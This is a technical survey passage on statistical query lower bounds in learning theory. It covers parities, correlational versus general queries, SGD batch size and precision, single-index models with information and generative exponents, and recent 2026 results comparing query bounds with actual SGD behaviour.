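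For parities, a subset of M targets has an average correlation of exactly 1/M, because only the self-correlations are non-zero. This is at most γ when M is at least 1/γ, so the statistical dimension is 2ᵈγ. Setting γ = τ² gives the same bound as Bessel's inequality, about 1.1 billion queries for 50 bits. Unlike the 1994 theorem, the formula treats the number of queries and the tolerance separately. This matters for hidden cliques, where the sample sizes that make the problem easy and hard differ only by a square.

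These dimensions give lower bounds that may be far below the number of queries needed. In 2016, Feldman found a quantity, the randomised statistical dimension, that determines this number almost exactly. It is defined by a game in which an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the alternatives and the learner then picks one query. The learner wants the query's expectation to differ from its value under D₀ by more than τ for as large a share of the alternatives as possible. If the smallest share the opponent can hold the learner to is 1/R, the dimension is R.

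A learner that may fail with probability δ needs at least R(1 − 2δ) queries to STAT(τ). If it can use STAT(τ/2) instead, R ln(1/δ) queries are enough for the same failure probability. For δ = 0.05, the lower and upper bounds are 0.9R and about 3R. The upper bound follows from a standard duality theorem for games, which guarantees a single distribution over queries from which a random draw detects any given alternative with probability at least 1/R. The learner draws from this distribution repeatedly.

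Feldman extends this to problems where the learner must find a solution, such as an accurate classifier. As in private multiplicative weights, the learner keeps an estimate of the data distribution and corrects it whenever a query exposes an error. It makes at most on the order of ln|X|/τ² corrections, where |X| is the number of possible examples. If no query exposes an error, a solution for the estimate also works for the real data. Finding these queries may still take an impractical amount of computation, since the theory counts queries, not running time.

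### What correlational queries lose

A correlational query has the form y·g(x). When labels are 1 or −1 and the distribution of inputs is known, a learner can do as well with only correlational queries as with general ones. Any query φ can then be written as a(x) + y·b(x). The learner can calculate the average of a(x) without the oracle, and y·b(x) is a correlational query.

With real-valued labels, restricting an algorithm to correlational queries can severely limit it. Suppose the inputs are d independent standard normal variables and the label y is the product of three of them. Different triples give uncorrelated targets, so by Bessel's inequality a correlational query gives information about only a few triples. But a general query can estimate the average of y²xᵢ², which is 3 if xᵢ is one of the three factors and 1 otherwise. If we clip rare large values, d such queries, one for each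 variable, are enough to find all three factors.

Goel and colleagues point out that, for this reason, uncorrelated targets alone cannot prove a bound against general queries when labels are real-valued. They can still prove a bound for gradient descent on squared error. If the model's prediction is h(x), the gradient of the expected loss is

E[∇(h(x) − y)²] = 2E[h(x)∇h(x)] − 2E[y∇h(x)].

The first term does not involve the label, and each coordinate of the second is a correlational query. The logistic gradient (g(θ·x) − y)x also has this form. The gradient of the absolute error |h(x) − y| does not, because it depends on the sign of h(x) − y, so correlational bounds do not apply to it.

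### A gradient that hardly depends on the target

The parity bound also applies to gradient training of any model h, including a large neural network that could represent every parity. In the gradient formula, only the term 2E[χ_S ∇h] depends on the target. If the derivative of h with respect to a parameter θⱼ is always at most 1 in absolute value, then by Bessel's inequality the squares of E[χ_S ∂h/∂θⱼ] over all 2ᵈ targets add up to at most 1. The root-mean-square of these expectations is therefore at most 2^(−d/2).

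For 50 bits, therefore, the target typically changes a gradient coordinate by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ or less. A sample average over 10,000 examples has an error of order 0.01, more than 100,000 times as large. With errors of this size, gradient descent may take the same path for almost every target as it does for random labels. The parameters may move a long way, but their movement barely depends on the hidden subset. A wider network or a better starting point chosen without knowledge of the subset does not change the calculation. Whether it also applies to SGD, which reads individual examples, is a separate question.

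### Bounds for shallow networks

Parities are an artificial target for a network with real-valued inputs. In *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Vempala and Wilmes (2019) instead consider polynomials of degree r on the unit sphere in d dimensions. They prove that gradient descent can get close to the best such polynomial using a network whose size is d raised to a constant multiple of r. Gradient descent trains only the output weights and reuses one sample about as large as the network. They also prove that query algorithms need a number of queries of the same general form, even if the tolerance shrinks like a power of 1/d with exponent proportional to r. For d = 100 and r = 3, dʳ is a million, ignoring the constant in the exponent, while the information-theoretic minimum is of order r log d, or about 14.

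The lower bound covers correlational queries, as well as general queries that change only gradually with the label. Without a limit of this kind, a query could depend on a very late decimal digit of a noiseless label, which no realistic learner could use.

Goel and colleagues study targets that are themselves small networks, with m hidden units, normally distributed inputs and no label noise. They prove that correlational queries need about d^(log m) queries, up to a constant in the exponent, unless the tolerance is about as small as the inverse of this number. Each of their targets depends on a hidden set S of log₂ m coordinates:

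f_S(x) = Σ_w χ(w)·σ(w·x_S/√|S|).

The sum runs over all m vectors w whose entries are each 1 or −1, χ(w) is the product of the entries of w, x_S is the part of x in S, and σ is the activation function, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid.

These targets are uncorrelated because of a symmetry. Changing the sign of a coordinate in S swaps each hidden unit with one that has the opposite output weight, so f_S changes sign. If S and T are different sets of the same size, some coordinate belongs to S but not to T. Changing its sign reverses f_S but leaves f_T and the input distribution unchanged. The average of f_S·f_T therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. With 1,000 input coordinates and 1,024 hidden units, S has ten coordinates and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such targets. Goel and colleagues also had to prove that the functions are far enough from zero that predicting zero would not be good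 enough.

For classification, each label is randomly 1 or −1, with an average given by a network of this kind. General queries then reduce to correlational ones, and the bound covers gradient descent on any efficiently computable loss.

Goel, Gollakota and Klivans show in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* that even a single unit is hard to fit when no unit matches the labels perfectly. They assume, for contradiction, that an efficient query algorithm can find the best-fitting ReLU for arbitrary labels. Calling it repeatedly and adding its outputs, as in gradient descent, would produce an efficient query learner for sums of ReLUs, but queries cannot learn such sums efficiently. The result covers general queries and real-valued labels.

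### Bounds on convex relaxations

Hard combinatorial problems are commonly replaced with convex ones, called relaxations. Query bounds can show that no relaxation of a certain kind works. Suppose a relaxation turns each constraint of a random satisfiability problem into a convex Lipschitz loss, so that the minimum average loss shows whether a hidden solution exists. Gradient descent could then find this minimum with about d(LR/ε)² queries. So if the satisfiability problem provably needs a very large number of queries, the relaxation must have a very large dimension d or a very large ratio LR/ε. Feldman notes that such bounds hold for general convex relaxations, whatever algorithm solves them.

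The Perceptron gives a similar result for feature maps. If some fixed list of features made every parity linearly separable with a margin γ, the query version of the Perceptron could learn parities. The number of features or 1/γ must therefore grow exponentially with d.

### New bounds in 2026

Several recent bounds use data that look normally distributed in every direction except a hidden one. Along that direction, the first m moments (the averages of the first m powers) match those of a normal distribution. If the angle between two possible hidden directions has cosine t, the correlation between their distributions is of order t^(m+1). Random directions in 10,000 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.01, so with m = 3 the correlation is around 10⁻⁸. The corresponding tolerance is 10⁻⁴, which gives an estimation complexity of about 100 million.

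*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) applies this method to estimating means and covariances from incomplete data. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) also gives an algorithm whose sample size matches the query bound up to a dimension-independent factor. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) uses similar powers of the cosine for labels that depend on one hidden direction.

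In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2026) study linear classifiers on normally distributed d-dimensional inputs with arbitrary labels. Query algorithms need complexity of about d^(1/ε²) to match the best linear classifier to within ε. The smoothed version is easier because the learner only has to come within ε of the error that the best classifier makes when normal noise of size σ is added to its inputs. For this version, Diakonikolas and Kane prove a lower bound with exponent 1/σ² + log(1/ε), while the best known algorithm has an exponent of about log(1/ε)/σ². Ignoring constants, these exponents are about 9 and 18 for ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, compared with 10,000 for the original problem.

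*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applies the parity argument to document search. In its construction, hidden parities of the keywords in a search request determine which documents are relevant. A small ReLU network can retrieve all the relevant documents, but a query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to do better than chance. The paper also reports that, on one benchmark, two fine-tuned models found over 95 per cent of the relevant documents for training requests but under 25 per cent for new requests. The theorem may not explain this failure, since a model that compares individual terms found 99.8 per cent for new requests on another benchmark, where one of the fine-tuned models found 7 per cent.

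### Algorithms that the bounds do not cover

A query bound does not prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm. Gaussian elimination can learn parity functions efficiently from correctly labelled examples, even though query algorithms cannot. It can also work when some labels are wrong. With 50 bits and a noise rate of 10 per cent, a learner can draw about 50 examples, solve the equations and test the result on further examples. All 50 labels are correct with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so about 200 attempts are usually enough. This approach becomes impractical as the number of bits grows, since 500 bits would take around 10²³ attempts.

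Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a method whose running time grows more slowly. Adding two examples modulo 2 gives a new valid equation, but the noise accumulates. The sum of j labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ν)ʲ,

so the method has to use short sums. For 50 bits, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the bits into five blocks of ten and draw 5,120 examples.
2. Group the examples by their last block, which has 1,024 possible values. Pick one example from each group, add it to all the others in the group and discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero.
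3. Repeat this for the next three blocks. At least 1,024 examples remain, each a sum of 16 original ones, and only the first block can be non-zero.
4. With probability of about 63 per cent, one of them has a single one, in the first position. Its label indicates whether the first bit belongs to the hidden subset.
5. At ν = 0.1 this label is correct only 51.4 per cent of the time, so repeat the procedure with new examples and take a majority vote. Find the other bits in the same way.

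For 50 bits, repeating Gaussian elimination takes less computation. But with the best block size, the new method takes time 2^(O(d/log d)) at any constant noise rate, which grows more slowly than an exponential in d. If the parity can involve only the first c·log d·log log d bits, for a suitable constant c, the time is polynomial. The number of such parities still grows faster than any polynomial, so query algorithms cannot learn them efficiently. This was the first proof that some problems can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not from queries.

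The method depends on finding examples that agree in a whole block, and an average over single examples cannot find them. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman also proved that allowing queries about up to order log d examples at a time does not enlarge the set of classes that a learner can predict slightly better than chance.

Lattice methods solve other problems that are hard for queries, provided that the data are almost exact. Suppose the label is the fractional part of w·x for a hidden vector w with large entries. Each label hides an unknown whole number kᵢ, since w·xᵢ = yᵢ + kᵢ. With d + 1 examples, the learner can write the last input as a combination Σ cᵢxᵢ of the others, which gives

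k_(d+1) − Σ cᵢkᵢ = Σ cᵢyᵢ − y_(d+1).

The learner knows everything here except the whole numbers. If the labels have enough correct digits, only one set of moderately sized whole numbers fits, and lattice basis reduction finds it in polynomial time. Linear algebra then gives w. A small error in each label makes many other sets fit equally well, so the method fails.

Query bounds can also be misleading for less exotic algorithms. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns that sharp query bounds are sometimes too pessimistic about how much data efficient algorithms need. Researchers have changed the query model to correct some of these predictions, but the survey describes the changes as after-the-fact fixes for particular problems.

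### Low-degree polynomial tests

Researchers also predict hardness by checking whether any low-degree polynomial of the whole sample can distinguish an alternative from the reference distribution. The low-degree advantage is the largest difference between such a polynomial's expectations under the two distributions, measured in standard deviations under the reference distribution. If the advantage stays small, researchers take this as evidence that no efficient, noise-tolerant algorithm exists.

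In 2021, Matthew Brennan and four colleagues proved that the low-degree and query methods give nearly the same predictions under certain conditions. Both depend on the correlation c between two alternatives drawn at random. A polynomial of degree r can combine at most r examples in any one term, and for n examples the squared advantage is at most

Σ C(n, i)·E[cⁱ], summed from i = 1 to r,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples. For parities, c is 1 if the two random subsets are the same and 0 otherwise, so E[cⁱ] = 2⁻ᵈ. With 50 bits, 1,000 examples and degree 4, the advantage is at most 0.006. The statistical dimension is large for the same reason: two random parities almost never coincide.

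The low-degree and statistical query methods do not always agree. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) describes a distribution that places a small share of its data exactly at the origin, while the reference distribution places none there. The low-degree advantage stays bounded even for degrees that grow like a power of the dimension. But a learner can tell the distributions apart by counting the zeros, and this works even if noise moves the points slightly. The count can be estimated with a single statistical query, φ(x) = 1 if x = 0 and 0 otherwise. If the share is 1 per cent, a tolerance of 0.004 is enough.

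In another version, the unusual points lie on an unknown line through the origin. An algorithm can look for two examples on the same line, but a query cannot compare examples. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that this version is hard for queries too. If they are right, queries cannot solve the problem efficiently although a simple, noise-tolerant algorithm can, and exact algebraic structure is not the only reason query bounds fail.

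### Learning parity with noise in late 2026

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman studied learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a hidden subset of d bits from random examples whose labels flip at a constant rate. If this problem is hard for all algorithms, the query bound for parities correctly reflects the difficulty of learning them from noisy data. Cryptographers also rely on a close relative, learning with errors (LWE), which uses a larger modulus instead of arithmetic modulo 2 and small numerical errors instead of label flips, as *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) explains.

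AI systems overturned several assumptions about hard problems in autumn 2026. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic satisfiability problem takes exponential time. On 30 November, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, described an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two versions of LWE. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but its constants make it impractical.

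Neither result solves learning parity with noise. The quantum algorithm applies to lattices with extra algebraic structure, whereas the inputs in noisy parity are unstructured random bits. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) treats unstructured LWE, but the running time is still far above polynomial. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) assumes that noisy parity has no polynomial-time algorithm. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (September 2026) still relies on the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman for a subexponential algorithm.

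The assumption that noisy parity is hard could still prove false, and recent experience is a reason to be less confident in it. A fast algorithm for noisy parity would show that parities are hard for query algorithms because of their restricted access to data, even when the labels are noisy. The query bound would still hold, because it is a theorem about that kind of access.

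## Deciding whether a query lower bound applies to stochastic gradient descent

Query lower bounds assume that an adversary may choose the errors in the answers, whereas SGD's errors come from sampling small batches. Papers often don't mention this difference. For example, *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) states that query hardness implies hardness for any gradient-based algorithm, because statistical queries can capture gradients. By contrast, *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (2019) notes that the known simulation of convex optimisation methods by queries covers gradient descent but excludes SGD.

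Whether a bound applies to a particular training run depends on the batch size, the numerical precision, the loss, whether SGD reuses examples, and how much the proof relies on adversarial errors.

### Batch size and precision

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) analyses SGD with limited numerical precision. At each step, the algorithm draws a new batch of b examples, clips every derivative to [−1, 1] and rounds each coordinate of the batch gradient to a nearby multiple of ρ. What this version of SGD can learn depends on how ρ compares with b.

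SGD can do no more than a query algorithm if

bρ² > C log(TN/δ),

where T is the number of steps, N the number of parameters and C an unspecified constant. The batch gradient is then so close to the population gradient that rounding hides the difference, and an oracle with tolerance ρ/8 can supply everything SGD uses. The run counts as TN queries.

Suppose ρ = 0.01 and SGD takes 100,000 steps on a million parameters, with δ = 0.05. If C is 1, the condition requires batches of about 283,000 examples. Even then, a lower bound rules out the run only if it exceeds 100 billion queries. For parities with a tolerance of ρ/8 = 0.00125, the bound from Bessel's inequality is about 1.8 billion queries at 50 bits, which is too low, and about 2 × 10²⁴ at 100 bits, which is high enough.

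At the other extreme, if bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any learner that uses individual examples. If the learner is efficient, the network's size and the number of steps stay polynomial. SGD can then learn parities by simulating Gaussian elimination. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon had already proved this for b = 1 in 2020. With ρ = 0.01, the condition holds for batches of up to 12 examples. Neither theorem applies to batch sizes between 12 and roughly 283,000, which include most common ones, and Abbe and colleagues left open what SGD can do in that range.

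### A network that reads single examples

The construction in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* first makes a gradient step store the answer to a query. Suppose labels are 0 or 1, the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², and the model is

f(x) = 1 − w·Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is a list of query values for the input x. At w = 0 the model predicts 1 for every input, so only examples with label 0 contribute to the gradient. One step of size 1 sets w to the batch average of Φ(x), with examples labelled 1 counted as zero. A model that starts by predicting 0 does the same for examples with label 1.

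The next query uses a new group of weights. Other parts of the network compute this query from the stored answers and count the steps. Training does not change these parts because they operate where the derivative of their activation functions is zero.

SGD can then extract a complete example from such answers. With a batch of 32, each example changes the average of a yes-or-no query by 1/32, so an answer with an error below 1/64 reveals exactly how many examples satisfy the query. The extraction works as follows:

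1. Count the examples in the batch whose first bit is 1. If there are 15, choose 1 as the first bit with probability 15/32, and otherwise choose 0.
2. Draw a new batch. Count the examples that begin with the chosen bit, and count how many of those have 1 as their second bit. Choose the second bit in proportion to these counts.
3. Continue in this way. If no example in a batch matches the bits chosen so far, draw another batch.
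4. After about five bits, often only one example in the batch matches. The same batch also provides the averages for all later bits, each of which is now 0 or 1/32, and these give the rest of the example.

The result has the same distribution as an ordinary random example. The method works because the difference between a batch average and the population average depends on the examples in the batch. The query model treats this difference as uninformative error, but here the network uses it as data.

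By the theorem's formula, SGD takes about 1.2 million steps to extract 60 examples with 50 input bits each, enough for Gaussian elimination, with a 5 per cent probability of failure. The randomness of SGD is not essential, because full-batch GD can do the same with n training examples if its precision ρ is less than 1/(8n), which means 17 bits for n = 10,000.

Abbe and colleagues do not believe that ordinary deep learning works like this. Their network needs a very particular starting point that encodes the algorithm it will simulate, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no single network can learn everything that is efficiently learnable. They also cite evidence that merely requiring the network's output to start near zero can greatly reduce what gradient methods can learn. Their theorem rules out a proof that SGD with small batches and precise gradients obeys query bounds on every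 network, so a proof for ordinary networks has to use some property that their constructed network lacks.

SGD is at least as powerful as query learning in this comparison. For any batch size, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any query algorithm, averaging answers over several batches where necessary.

### Which queries a loss allows

Many published bounds cover only correlational queries, which, as shown earlier, are enough to describe gradient descent on squared error. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, examined what other losses allow. They define a differentiable learning query as the derivative

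φ(x, y) = ∂ℓ(f(x, ω), y)/∂ω at ω = 0,

where f can be any model with a parameter ω. By the chain rule, this equals ℓ′(f(x, 0), y)·g(x), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction and g(x) is the derivative of the prediction with respect to ω.

For absolute error, ℓ′ is 1 if the prediction is above the label and −1 if it is below. The learner can therefore test whether a label is above any chosen threshold by setting the prediction to that threshold.

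One of Joshi and colleagues' examples shows how much this matters. The inputs are d random bits with values 1 and −1, and the label depends on four unknown bits:

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄.

The label is uncorrelated with every single bit and with every product of two bits. A learner restricted to correlational queries has to look for a product of three, and for d = 1,000 there are about 166 million triples. But the label equals 4 only when all four relevant bits are 1, and it is never 3. With absolute error and a constant prediction of 3, the learner can query

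φᵢ(x, y) = xᵢ if y < 3, and −xᵢ if y > 3.

Its average is −0.125 for the four relevant bits and 0 for all others. A thousand queries with a tolerance of 0.06 therefore identify the relevant bits.

Learning this target generally takes on the order of d³ queries with squared error and on the order of d with absolute error. Joshi and colleagues proved that, for targets that depend on a few inputs, absolute error and exponential loss give the same order of complexity as unrestricted queries. Some other losses give a complexity strictly between those of correlational and unrestricted queries. The choice of loss makes no such difference if labels are binary and the learner knows the input distribution.

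A target can also be easy for squared error if the learner can find its relevant bits one at a time. For

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

correlational queries first reveal x₁, then x₂ through the product x₁x₂, and so on. This takes on the order of d adaptive queries. A learner that fixes its queries in advance needs on the order of d⁴, because it cannot use x₁ to find x₂. Joshi and colleagues compare the second case to taking a single gradient step.

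The leap exponent is the largest number of new bits that a learner has to find at once. It is 1 for this target and 3 for the previous one under squared error. Joshi and colleagues show that one-pass SGD on a two-layer network with binary inputs and suitably scaled weights learns targets with leap exponent 1 in order d steps. For larger exponents, SGD remains near a poor solution for more than order d steps.

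This agreement is useful evidence, but it does not make differentiable learning queries equivalent to SGD. A query algorithm may evaluate the gradient of any model at any point, whereas SGD evaluates gradients only at the points its own updates reach. On the other hand, the query bounds assume worst-case errors, which Joshi and colleagues consider much more pessimistic than sampling errors.

### Targets with one hidden direction

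The effect of reusing examples is easiest to analyse for single-index models. In these models, the input x consists of d independent standard normal variables, and the label depends on x only through z = w*·x, where w* is an unknown vector of length 1 that the learner has to find.

Two numbers describe how hard this is. Both use the Hermite polynomials, a sequence of polynomials that are mutually uncorrelated when z is standard normal. The first three are

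h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

- **Information exponent (p):** the smallest degree p ≥ 1 for which E[y·h_p(z)] is not zero.
- **Generative exponent (q):** the smallest degree q ≥ 1 for which the average of h_q(z) among examples with the same label, E[h_q(z) | y], is not zero for every label.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues introduced the generative exponent, q, in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024). They showed that q is the smallest information exponent the learner can obtain by replacing y with some function of y, so q is never larger than p, the information exponent for y itself.

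For y = z³ − 3z, the information exponent is 3, because y is uncorrelated with z and z². But y exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2. If the learner replaces y with a yes-or-no label for whether y exceeds 2, the new label is correlated with z, so the generative exponent is 1.

A correlational learner needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance τ of at most about d^(−p/4). Setting τ to 1/√n, the usual size of a sampling error, turns this into a sample of order d^(p/2). The same substitution gives d^(q/2) for unrestricted queries. Damian and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that needs a sample of about this size, or about d examples if that is larger, since no method can work with fewer. The table shows the predicted sample sizes for d = 1,000, without constants or logarithms.

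| Label | p | q | One-pass SGD, d^(p−1) | Correlational queries, d^(p/2) | Unrestricted queries, d^(q/2) or d if larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 1 million | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |
| z times independent normal noise | Infinite | 2 | No finite size | No finite size | 1,000 |

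In the last row, the average label is zero for every input, so correlational queries give no information. Squaring the label solves the problem because the average of y² is z².

The column for one-pass SGD follows from a signal-to-noise calculation in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*. For a single neuron with squared error, it goes roughly as follows:

1. A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with w*.
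2. At this overlap, the expected gradient has a component of order d^(−(p−1)/2) along w*.
3. The gradient for one example has a squared length of order d, so its squared signal-to-noise ratio is about d^(−(p−1))/d = d^(−p).
4. Averaging n examples raises this to nd^(−p). A useful step has to do better than a random direction, whose squared overlap with w* is 1/d. This requires n ≥ d^(p−1).

For p above 2, plain one-pass SGD therefore needs more examples than the correlational lower bound. Damian and colleagues report that smoothing the loss closes this gap. The bound is a valid minimum, but it can be a poor estimate of how many examples plain SGD needs.

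### Using a batch twice

Reusing examples caused overfitting in the convex constructions described earlier, but for single-index models it can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Lee, Oko and colleagues point out in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) that the second gradient step on the same data applies a nonlinear function to the label, even with squared error.

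Consider one neuron that outputs σ(w·x), where σ is its activation function. If the output is small compared with the label, the gradient of ½(σ(w·x) − y)² is approximately −yσ′(w·x)x. A step of size η changes w to

w₂ = w + ηyσ′(w·x)x.

When the neuron receives the same example again, its input is

w₂·x = w·x + ηyσ′(w·x)‖x‖².

The squared length ‖x‖² is about d, so with η of order 1/d the neuron's input shifts by an amount of the same order as y. The second gradient is −yσ′(w₂·x)x, in which the label now appears inside σ′ as well as outside it. For instance, if σ(u) = u²/2, then σ′(u) = u and the second gradient is

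−(y + cy²)(w·x)x, where c = η‖x‖².

A correlational query could not produce the y² term. If SGD uses a new example x′ for the second step, the corresponding shift is proportional to ηx·x′, which is only of order 1/√d because two random inputs are nearly perpendicular.

For the label y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the average of y(u·x)² is zero for every direction u, so this correlational query cannot help find the hidden direction. The average of y²(u·x)² is 216 if u is the hidden direction and 24 if u is perpendicular to it. SGD can detect this difference by using the same batch twice.

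Lee and colleagues use this effect to learn polynomials of one hidden direction with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The generative exponent of a polynomial is at most 2, whatever its degree. Reuse reduces the prediction in the table's second row from a billion examples to about 1,000. For targets with q ≥ 3, their method needs about d^(q−1) examples. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* reaches the query bound of d^(q/2) by also perturbing the weights.

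Squared-error loss is therefore not enough to guarantee that a correlational bound covers a training run. The bound may fail if SGD takes several steps on each batch or makes several passes through the data. The step size also matters, because the shift in the calculation above disappears when η is much smaller than 1/d. Bounds for unrestricted queries are safer because they already allow the learner to transform the label.

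### Adversarial errors and sampling errors

The sample sizes that the table derives from query bounds all use the rule τ ≈ 1/√n. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) calls this rule a heuristic and acknowledges a gap between correlational queries and SGD because their errors have different structures. The paper still uses the bound as a baseline. For a sum of M functions, each with its own hidden direction and information exponent p, the rule gives a sample size of order Md^(p/2).

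Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, argue that this baseline can mislead. The error in a stochastic gradient is zero on average, depends on the data, may be larger in some directions than in others, and changes during training. A statistical query oracle, by contrast, may place its entire error where it does the most harm. Barzilai and Shamir describe three problems in which this difference has a large effect.

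One example is estimating the mean of random d × d matrices with spectral norm at most 1, to within a constant error in that norm. A query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance that shrinks polynomially with d, so the rule predicts a polynomial number of examples. Averaging the examples directly takes only order log d of them. SGD can compute this average by minimising the linear loss −trace(WX), because each step adds a multiple of one example to W.

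In the spiked matrix problem, each example is vvᵀ plus a d × d matrix of independent standard normal noise, and the task is to find the unit vector v. A query bound predicts that this takes order d² examples, but order d is enough for gradient methods on the averaged matrix. The extra factor of d comes from allowing an adversary to control the noise. At a random unit vector w, multiplying the average of n examples by w gives a signal of length about 1/√d and noise of length about √(d/n), so an adversary can cancel the signal unless n is at least about d². Random noise is nearly perpendicular to v, so it does not cancel the signal, and repeated steps can amplify the signal even when the noise is longer.

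Suppose the input consists of d random bits with values 1 and −1, and the label copies one of them. With a million bits, 27 examples are enough to identify the right one with probability above 99 per cent, because each wrong bit agrees with all 27 labels with probability 2⁻²⁷. Barzilai and Shamir cite a 2020 result that SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network also solves this problem, in a number of steps of order log d.

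The query bound assumes an oracle that answers vector queries, each of which maps every example to a vector of length at most 1. The oracle's answer may differ from the true average by a vector of length up to τ. The proof uses Bessel's inequality to show that a learner needs at least τ²d/2 such queries to succeed with probability at least ½ + 1/d. For d = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.1, this is 5,000 queries. If each query corresponds to one SGD step with a new example, the bound predicts that SGD needs at least 5,000 examples instead of a few dozen. The result is the same for a VSTAT-like oracle whose error shrinks with the typical length of the query vector.

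The natural query is yx/√d, where dividing by √d gives the vector length 1. Its average is 1/√d = 0.001 at the relevant bit and 0 elsewhere. The oracle can replace this entry with 0 and introduce an error of only 0.001, which is within its tolerance of 0.1. Sampling error, by contrast, is spread across all million entries, so it rarely obscures the relevant one.

### How much of the failure comes from the Euclidean oracle

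If the learner in the one-bit example instead uses the scalar queries found in the rest of the theory, even an adversarial oracle cannot hide the relevant bit. The learner submits yxⱼ separately for each of the million bits, with a tolerance of 0.4. The true average is 1 for the relevant bit and 0 for the others, so the oracle's answer must be at least 0.6 for the relevant bit and at most 0.4 for every other bit.

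The learner can write down all these queries in advance, so one sample of about 240 examples is enough to answer them all with 99 per cent confidence. This is more than 27, but it again grows only with the logarithm of d. In their analysis of batches, Abbe and colleagues use an oracle of this kind, which answers a list of queries from a shared batch and limits the error in each entry separately. With their oracle, the learner can solve the problem with a single query, the vector yx.

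Much of the apparent failure therefore comes from the Euclidean oracle, which allows an error large enough to erase one small entry, and from the prediction's assumption that every query needs at least one new example. In the scalar version, the learner still makes a million queries but does not need a large number of examples. Estimating sample size from a query bound requires knowing how many queries can share a sample.

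The matrix-mean example is stronger evidence against query bounds because sharing one sample among all the queries does not resolve it. A query algorithm with a constant tolerance needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, so the union bound still requires a number of examples polynomial in d. In the spiked-matrix problem, too, Barzilai and Shamir attribute the wrong prediction to adversarial errors, not to how one counts the queries.

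### A lower bound for unmodified SGD

Barzilai and Shamir also prove a lower bound for SGD without using an oracle. For a target with information exponent p, SGD needs on the order of d^(p−1) steps, or order d if p = 1, before its loss improves noticeably. These counts ignore logarithms and factors that do not depend on d. Each step uses one new example, so the same bound applies to the number of examples. For p = 4 and d = 1,000, the bound is about a billion steps, as in the table for one-pass SGD.

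Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues had found the same exponent in 2021, but for a version of SGD that keeps the weights on a sphere and uses very small steps. The new theorem has neither restriction, although it still makes several assumptions:

- The inputs are standard normal, and the target is bounded.
- The loss is the correlation loss, −y·f(x).
- SGD starts from random first-layer weights with variance 1/d, and its step size is at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithms.
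- The network has two layers, and its activation function has a bounded derivative that is not close to zero for nearly all inputs. Standard choices such as the ReLU and the sigmoid qualify.

To see why the bound holds, consider a single neuron with weight vector w. Its gradient for an example x is a·x, where a is a number that depends on the example and the current network. If a were constant, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and their overlap with w* would stay near 1/√d. At this overlap, the expected gradient has length of order d^(−(p−1)/2). Over T steps, this drift can contribute an amount proportional to T, while random movements grow like √T. The drift becomes noticeable only when

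T·d^(−(p−1)/2) ≥ √T, or T ≥ d^(p−1).

In a real run, a depends on x and on all earlier examples. The proof shows that the weights still behave much like a random walk if rare, very large gradients do not dominate. Barzilai and Shamir measure how much such gradients can dominate with the gradient condition number κ, which is the largest possible squared length of the gradient with respect to the first layer's output, divided by the smallest mean square of that gradient in any direction during training. They prove that κ stays bounded as d grows for the two-layer networks in the theorem.

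Their method also covers a continuous analogue of parity functions, y = sin(u·x), where u is an unknown vector of length √d. Under similar assumptions and with step sizes of at most 1/d, the loss of a two-layer network stays almost unchanged for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps if d is large enough and the width is polynomial in d. For d = 1,000,000, that is about 10⁴³ steps. The result holds even if the neurons use a sine activation, so that each has the same form as the target. Query bounds already implied that gradient methods with small adversarial errors would fail here, and the theorem extends this to ordinary sampling errors.

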